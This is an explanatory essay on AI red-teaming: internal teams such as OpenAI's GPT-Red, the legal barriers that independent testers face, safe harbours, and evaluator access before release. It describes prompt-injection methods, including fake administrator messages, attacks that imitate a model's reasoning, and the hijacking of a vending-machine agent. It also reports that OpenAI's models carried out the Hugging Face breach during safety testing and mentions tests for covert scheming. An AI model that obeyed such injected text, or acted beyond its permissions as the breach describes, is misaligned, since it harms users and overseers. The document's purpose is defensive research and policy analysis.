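Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026, but only to its trusted partners, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. On this evidence, restricting Mythos 5 kept comparable hacking ability away from the public for about five months.

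Attackers may not need to wait even that long. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can do real harm with capable mid-tier systems. In an experiment by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Attackers can also practise on an open model in order to break a closed one, but this is less reliable than using the open model itself to do harm, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. OpenAI's researchers trained an automated attacker against nine of the company's own models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, where it did not always work. An attacker who finds a successful attack on an open model still has to try it on the closed one, where the developer can see the attempt.

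Honest testers can also download open-weight models and practice on them, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. But a flaw found this way is only known to affect the open model, so a tester has to confirm it on the closed product, under her own name, before that product's developer has much reason to act.

### What attackers lack

Attackers normally lack a closed model's weights, training data and filter settings, and their accounts limit how many requests they can send. The developer's staff can also test a model for weeks or months before attackers can prompt it. Raschka points out that developers may have reached a given score with private models before releasing anything, so their staff's lead over anyone using open-weight models may be longer than the gap between public releases.

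### The developer's own red team

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the advantages of an internal red team at a time when the idea of using one model to attack another was fairly new. They named four:

- Customers face limits on how many requests they can send, while staff are limited only by computing power.
- Staff have more access to the model and its training data. They can check, for example, whether a phone number in an answer comes from the data.
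- Staff know details that the company keeps private, which tells them where to look.
- Staff can test before adversaries do, and the developer can fix what they find before release.

An experiment at DeepMind shows how much the first advantage, testing at scale, helps. Researchers had a language model write 500,000 questions, put them to a chatbot, and used a third model to pick out offensive replies. Only 3.7% of the questions drew one, but that came to 18,444 failures. A person typing questions by hand for an afternoon might have found a handful.

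The authors knew that people outside the company could use the same technique. An internal team's lead therefore depends on having more queries and information than outsiders and using them first.

### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI has since taken this approach much further. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red-teamer meant to find attacks on the company's browser agent before outsiders did. Its successor is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain the method. They started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The attacker trains against a varied group of defender models that are learning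 at the same time. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as summarising a web page or fixing a program, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, for example one search result or the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out a secret key.
3. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it may alter. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises it, as a human red-teamer would.
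4. GPT-Red submits its final version. Automatic checks give it a score of zero if it broke the rules, for instance by editing something that a real attacker could not reach.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
6. GPT-Red scores if the attack achieves its goal. The defender scores by resisting the attack and still finishing the task.
7. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

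In this process, called self-play, GPT-Red has to find a new trick whenever the defenders learn to resist an old one, and the defenders then learn from the harder attack. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on one narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's particular weakness.

Wallace and colleagues somewhat understate the attacker's access when they call it black-box and say that they modelled it on a realistic adversary. GPT-Red is sometimes shown everything the defender did after receiving the attack, and it is often shown the probabilities the defender gave to each word, which normally count as grey-box access. Its training also used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training a commercial model, which no university and few criminals could afford.

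### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Its special training explains only part of that lead. With one attempt, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers, and it did much better once it could try its attacks on the defender and revise them.

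GPT-Red also succeeded against a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The message that worked was written to look as if it came from a trusted administrator.

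OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The clearest gain was against attacks that imitate the model's own written reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. In the tests by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are entered straight into the conversation, now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time, and that the model did not become less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

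GPT-5.6 did worse against less familiar attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. They also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including all those involving AI agents that write software. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. Some of the recorded failures were errors in the automatic grading, so the true figures may be a little higher.

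In a rerun of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly, and at a 4% success rate, 17 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Real attackers should need more attempts, because most are much less skilled at this than GPT-Red and the test left out the product's other safeguards. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the original competition, though they wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

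### What internal teams miss

GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injection and less on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, such as help with biological weapons. The 0.05% figure is therefore very weak evidence about the misuse that worries governments most.

Commercial interest may be part of the reason, although Wallace and colleagues do not say so. A developer will want to stop its AI from leaking a customer's data and from helping someone harm a person who isn't a customer, but the leak costs it money sooner because the customer leaves. Commercial interest can also affect which results people hear about. OpenAI's announcement gives the 0.05% figure but omits that resistance fell to little more than half on some of the unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI did not hide those figures, since it also published the technical paper that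 contains them.

An internal team also has to decide in advance what counts as an attack, and the team does not test anything outside that definition. GPT-Red may alter only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files in each task, while a real attacker could plant text in several places. In its jailbreak training, the checks reject any attack that does not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. These checks keep GPT-Red from winning with nonsense that teaches the defender nothing useful, but they also exclude implausible conversations that a real attacker could use.

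The classic example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". More testing for the kinds of abuse it had anticipated would not have helped.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice. GPT-Red was developed from GPT-5.5, the defenders come from the same company, and language models do some of the judging. If all of them fail to recognise some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it and the developer never learns about it. Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that a biased attacker model neglects some topics and a flawed judge overlooks some failures. In their most aggressive setup, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive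 reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept repeating what worked. OpenAI later described the same problem in automated red-teaming generally, which tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that did not work. Self-play with many defenders seems to have reduced the problem without removing the models' shared assumptions.

Assumptions about where danger lies also affect monitoring. After a breach involving Hugging Face, a site where people share models, OpenAI disclosed that it had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover every training run or other job in which a model could use tools. Each choice had a sensible reason, but a team that sets its own priorities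 has trouble seeing what they leave out.

Release dates also limit what a red team can find, though there is less direct evidence for this. OpenAI says that human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, which limits how quickly it can find new kinds of failure. A team with a fixed release date will tend to run the tests it already has and postpone the open-ended search for new failures. Attackers can begin that search on release day and continue for as long as the model is in use.

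### The case for relying on insiders

A developer can fairly reply that its own staff are still the best testers, because they have the most access, start first and can repair what they find. The illustrative calculation in the previous section showed how much depends on repair, and GPT-Red has a strong advantage there. Its attacks go straight into the training of the next model, so nobody has to read a report or settle which department is responsible. It can also produce far more examples than any group of people, so a repair is more likely to cover variations of an attack and not just one wording.

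This argument works well for the kinds of attack the developer already looks for. If OpenAI wants to know whether a hostile email can hijack its agent, ten university groups with ordinary accounts will probably add little to what GPT-Red finds.

It is a weaker argument for everything else. More access helps a team search an area thoroughly once someone has decided to search it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never considered. They also note that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered the trick of imitating a model's reasoning at about the same time as GPT-Red. So outsiders can find an important attack without anything like OpenAI's resources, and presumably attackers can too.

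*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red. It does not share GPT-Red, because the model would be as useful to criminals as to anyone else. This precaution is reasonable, but it widens the gap between what insiders and outside testers can do.

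### How the advantages are divided

For a closed model, an independent tester without a contract compares with the other two groups roughly like this:

| | Attacker | Developer's own team | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can carry on after a ban | Yes, at a price | Needs no customer account | No |
| Can work without giving a name | Yes | No | Rarely, if she wants to publish |
| Can practise on open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
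| Requests to the closed model | As many as his accounts allow | As many as the computing budget allows | As many as one account allows |
| Internals and training data | No | Yes, depending on the job | No |
| Access before release | No | Yes | No |
| Can repair what turns up | No, and has no wish to | Yes | No |
| Chooses what to look for | Yes | Within the company's priorities | Yes |

Malicious insiders are a separate danger, since they would combine an employee's access with an attacker's aims. Unlike an outside attacker, an independent tester can't risk losing her account, which is an important disadvantage. She also lacks most of what the developer's team has, including its query allowance, access to the model's internals, time before release and the ability to fix problems. Contracted evaluators get some of these for a few weeks. The independent tester's main advantage over the developer's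 team is that nobody at the company decides what she examines. Attackers have the same freedom, but they have strong reasons to keep their findings secret.

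## Rules and laws that stop independent testers

Independent testers can choose what to examine, but many of the tests they would choose break the developer's rules, and some may break the law. Most of these rules exist to stop misuse, but they rely on the threat of a closed account, a lawsuit or prosecution, which deters researchers more than criminals.

### Terms of use and closed accounts

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and its terms of service make the list binding. A customer who gets a chatbot to write hate speech breaks the contract even if she only wanted to show that the filter was weak. The company can then close her account or sue her.

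Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared how seven companies treated independent testing in March 2024, when their models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited jailbreaking and similar research. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for an enforcement decision, and they found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher whose account was closed by Anthropic or Cohere could therefore expect neither a reason nor an appeal.

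The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most details to protect the researchers. It does describe one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. A criminal with stolen cards can get around those blocks more easily than an artist can. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn customers who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

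Nobody seems to have a good count of such suspensions. Longpre et al. say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and their evidence about researchers' fears comes from informal conversations with colleagues. This evidence could understate the problem, because the conversations left out anyone the rules had already scared off, or overstate it, because people who have had trouble with a company are more likely to want to talk about it.

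A banned researcher also loses access to the model for all her other work on it. Some researchers therefore wait for someone else to go first, or study milder attacks, for example using text when images would reveal more. Others share their findings only with close contacts. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the company. Much of the work in 2024 was on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and attack without risking an account.

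*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes all this as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. That is a little harsh on the companies, which wrote their terms with criminals in mind. But a researcher can't tell beforehand whether a company will ignore her, thank her or close her account, so she has to plan for losing the account.

Rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time, also hold back honest testers more than attackers. In the earlier example, a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 tries. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a tester with one account would wait ten days on average to see it, while an attacker with 40 accounts would wait six hours. Developers also use rate limits to share out computing power, so they are unlikely to abolish them, but they could raise them for testers they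 know.

### Computer misuse law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It allows a company to sue anyone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have, and many violations are also crimes. It is unclear how far the law applies to jailbreaks, because the tester uses her own account and the prompt box the company provides, but in a way the company forbids.

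Companies do accuse outside testers of hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tried to have the *New York Times*' copyright suit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The *Times* can afford lawyers to fight such an allegation, but a doctoral student would probably give up the project.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws and may not protect a researcher who looks for racial bias or bad medical advice. It also binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

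The position had changed little by August 2026. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from a group that campaigns for legal protection of researchers, compares it with a presidential memorandum signed that month. The memorandum lets vetted private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations if two officials approve each operation and the company posts a bond of at least $1 million. Good-faith researchers still depend on the 1986 Act and the discretion of prosecutors. The two groups do different work and may not need the same treatment, but the comparison shows that the government can set up a formal authorisation system when it wants one. Even that system appears to give the companies no protection from civil suits.

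Computer misuse law applies to attackers as well as independent testers, and prosecutors have far more reason to pursue the attackers. But someone who plans to use a model for fraud or extortion has already accepted the risk of prison. A possible extra charge for the jailbreak will hardly deter them, particularly if they live in a country that does not extradite.

### Copyright law and digital locks

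Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as DVD encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright covers software, so the section can also apply to AI systems. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists.

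In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for another exemption, for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the Council and a group of academics wanted it to go beyond security and safety, so that it would also have protected people who test for problems such as discrimination, inaccuracy or fake intimate images. The Department of Justice and some members of Congress also wrote to call for protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists speakers including Longpre and HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws. It also lists the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and any change to Section 1201 affects them too.

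The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption for AI security research in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that one reason was that supporters had not produced enough evidence that Section 1201 significantly deterred researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) requires that the ban on bypassing access controls be the cause of the harm an exemption would relieve. Researchers had plenty of evidence that they feared losing their accounts, but an exemption from copyright law would not have stopped companies from closing them.

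The Office also concluded that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three: jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had represented the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification, so he had some reason to present the outcome as a success. The conclusion is still useful, because if a company threatens to sue a researcher under Section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt, she can cite the Office's reading of the law.

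The decision leaves researchers exposed in other ways. Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. Someone who decrypts a model stored on a phone to test it for racial bias may therefore be breaking the law, while someone who decrypts it to look for a security flaw may be covered by the existing exemption. The decision also does not affect contracts or computer misuse law. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban does not violate Section 1201, but she probably violates the terms of service, and the company could argue that she had no authorisation to come back.

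According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the next round of exemptions were due by August 24, 2026, and in October the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on medical device repair, which it will reconsider. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research, so that exemption will probably continue until October 2030. A new exemption for AI research could begin in October 2027 at the earliest, and only if someone petitioned for it in time.

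### When the test itself is a crime

Some tests put the tester at legal risk because they can produce illegal material. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. To test directly whether an image generator will make such a picture, the tester has to ask it for one, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has created it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove this material from the internet, explains in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers in the UK could commit an offence this way even if they created the image inadvertently.

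A cautious developer can test similar lawful requests and infer how the model would handle the illegal ones, but that leaves some doubt about whether the safeguards hold. Someone who wants the images already intends to break the law and can run an open-weight image model at home. The Foundation recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Some of that increase in reports could come from people looking harder.

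In November 2025, the British government proposed letting the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these testers could check models before release. Some campaigners told the BBC that more still needed to be done.

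A UK government policy paper explains that the Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for investigating systems that generate child abuse images, and to let testers retain the resulting information. The government replaced it with a wider power to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extends the plan to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent. Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented the amendments to the House of Lords on November 27, 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

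The amendments give a tester no defence until ministers have made regulations and authorised her, and she must then keep to their conditions. She cannot run the test first and plead good intentions later. This excludes most independent researchers, which seems right for this material, because the test output can itself do harm if it leaks and a few specialist organisations can probably do most of the useful testing. Testing for jailbreaks in general is different because it benefits from many people trying many things.

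The United States protections described above do not solve this problem. The Justice Department's 2022 policy concerns computer misuse charges, and the copyright exemptions concern digital locks. A company's promise not to sue does not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly getting a model to generate some kinds of content can be illegal even when the purpose is red-teaming. They recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers. They think a firm guarantee might need a statute. Without that guarantee, careful American testers have a strong reason not to test this part of a model's safeguards.

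### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies adopt two safe harbours for everything that is not a crime. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or bans.

Under their legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under the DMCA, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that she acted in good faith.

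In return, she tests only the systems the company has listed, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she has to stop, report it at once and delete her copies. The protection covers only people who follow these rules.

The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, because an automatic filter can still cut off a researcher whom nobody will sue. The company agrees to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. It offers a research programme with independent and timely review of proposals. Anyone whose account it restricts can appeal through a transparent process, and the company restores the account if the research turns out to have been in good faith.

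Some companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This makes the protection much weaker, because researchers need it most when they have found something embarrassing, which is when the company has most reason to doubt their motives.

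Adoption since then has been patchy. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. A safe harbour that IBM (2025) published the same month defines good-faith research as testing or investigating a "security flaw or vulnerability", which might include a jailbreak but probably not a tendency to give worse answers to people who write in dialect.

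In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise and legally protect testing of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's existing safe harbour for security research. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and written authorisation may help to distinguish a researcher's test from one.

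HackerOne works with many companies, so its text could spread faster than a proposal from academics. But the text protects a tester only from the organisations that adopt it, and researchers worry most about the few companies that develop frontier models. It also resembles the legal safe harbour more than the technical one, so a company could adopt it in full and its monitoring could still close a researcher's account automatically.

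### The companies' reply

Developers have a serious objection to exempting research from their rules. Any misuser could then claim to be doing research, and staff who see only his prompts would find it hard to prove otherwise. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users without notable cost to the developer, but they believe it can be done.

The objection is weak against the legal safe harbour. A company can sue someone for misuse only if it knows who they are, and most attackers hide their identity. An attacker who was sued would have to show that he had followed the disclosure rules by reporting the flaw to the company and keeping it quiet. Doing so would have meant giving up the jailbreak he wanted to use. The main drawback for the company is that it would lose the final say over what counts as good faith, and might sometimes have to argue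 the point in court.

It is much stronger against the technical safe harbour, because there the company must quickly judge someone it knows little about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring flags 10,000 accounts in a month for repeated jailbreak attempts, and that 100 of them belong to honest testers. The company suspends them all and allows appeals. All the honest testers appeal, and reviewers accept 95% of their appeals and 5% of those from misusers.

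| Rule | Honest testers who can continue | Misusers who can continue |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone who claims to be a researcher may continue | 100 | 9,900 |
| Appeals, and every misuser appeals | 95 | 495 |
| Appeals, and one misuser in 50 appeals | 95 | About 10 |

On these figures, a blanket exemption would make no sense. If everyone appealed, even fairly accurate reviewers would let in five misusers for every honest tester, because honest testers are so rare among the flagged accounts. But most misusers would not appeal, because buying another account is less trouble than giving a name and describing a project. Many of them will be back within a day this way, so the zero for misusers in the first row is too low.

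Falsely claiming to be a researcher is therefore worth little more to someone planning misuse than the price of a new account. In the previous section's example, a new account cost $20, or $520 if he also needed a forged identity. Stricter identity checks make the false claim more valuable, but they also make it easier for the company to verify who is making it.

Appeals come after the damage is done. A researcher who waits three weeks for a decision may find that the company has changed the model and that her earlier results no longer apply. Registering researchers before they start work avoids this. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers, and give each one its own API keys so that the company can trace misuse to the organisation that vouched for the researcher. Meta had already shared social media data with researchers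 through the University of Michigan in a similar way.

Registration would mostly stop people from using research as a pretext for misuse, since they would have to deceive a university before they could deceive the company. But a university that is held responsible for any misuse will be cautious about whom it approves, and the artist who tested Midjourney may have no university to ask. Companies could also choose only friendly partners. Offering registration to people with institutions and appeals to everyone else would cover more honest testers than either would alone, without giving anyone a blanket exemption.

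Longpre and colleagues want the safe harbours to cover every kind of output that a company's usage policy forbids. That works well for hate speech, because one more example on a researcher's laptop harms nobody. But it would also protect a researcher who gets a model to write accurate instructions for spreading a disease, and a conduct rule requiring 90 days of confidentiality would not help much if somebody stole the laptop. A developer could reasonably exclude such outputs from its general safe harbour and leave that testing to contracted evaluators. It has much less reason to exclude bias, privacy leaks or ordinary jailbreaks.

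## How evaluators and governments get access before release

Contracted evaluators can run tests that would get an independent researcher's account banned, and they can run them before any attacker has the model. But testing before release depends on companies choosing to work with outsiders, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* pointed out in July 2026.

### From invitation to publication

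Contracts differ, but an outside evaluation usually goes through six steps.

1. The developer invites an evaluator. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased closed model without its consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations since March 2023, and the only ones without company involvement were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish weights.
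2. The two sides agree terms on scope, secrecy and publication. The developer may also vet individuals. OpenAI, for instance, must approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises. Evaluators offer discretion in return. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename.
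3. The developer supplies the model, and decides which versions to hand over. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that evaluators of its o3 model got early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch.
4. The evaluator runs its tests. It has most control at this step, because outside teams generally use their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning of laboratory work, and offensive hacking. The developer still sets the number of days and the limit on requests.
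5. The developer reads the draft report and asks for redactions.
6. The evaluator publishes its report, the developer summarises the findings in the document it releases with the model, or both. OpenAI says it includes outside findings "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI judges what is relevant.

The evaluator decides how to test and what to conclude, but the developer decides nearly everything else, including the release date. Unless the contract prohibits this, the developer can release the model before the evaluator has finished writing up its findings.

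### How much time evaluators get

Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, whose three access levels start at 20 business days. In a few days an evaluator can run existing tests, but has little time to design new ones for the model or to find out whether a surprising result came from the model or from a bug in the test. A short window can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

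By July 2026, some testers told Axios, they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and quickly reached its rate limit.

Sharing a connection and having only a short time to test multiply each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connection accepts 10,000 requests a day and five teams share it equally for five working days. Each team can send 10,000 requests. If the model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, a team has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. A team with its own connection for 20 working days could send 200,000 requests, which raises the chance to 86.5%. In this example, sharing reduces the number of requests slightly more than the short window does, by a factor of five rather than four. A developer that refuses to move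 its release date could therefore still help a lot by giving each team its own connection, which would require only more computing power.

Good tests are also expensive, however much access evaluators have to the model. A customer asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would require buying information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

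Evaluators have had more time when the work was not tied to a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning.

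### How redaction works in practice

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what happens between finishing an evaluation and publishing it. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the danger from the company's models is acceptably low.

METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

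METR published two versions of that review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommends the first. Without that version, readers would have seen a corrected report and a milder review without knowing how weak the original argument was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on private material from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report.

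METR had a private version of the August 2026 report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this finding even though it was unwelcome.

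METR published this review alongside its heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that study, METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

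A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the material was highly commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have it. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Members of Parliament, like everyone else, therefore have to trust METR's conclusion. That trust may well be justified, but an outside evaluation is meant to reduce how much people have to take on trust, and in this case they mostly have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

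### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026 several evaluators were arguing that testing the finished model comes too late. Their main example was the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's models carried out by themselves during safety testing, before any release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. An evaluator with access only to the model can't check this coverage.

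In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

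Anthropic began by giving six METR employees internal access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks in the office, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions, but only of sensitive information in categories it defined beforehand. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, which weakens this limit on redactions.

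OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each organisation has its own subject and gets access suited to it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form |
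| Scope | Anthropic's risks in general | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; then its monitoring |
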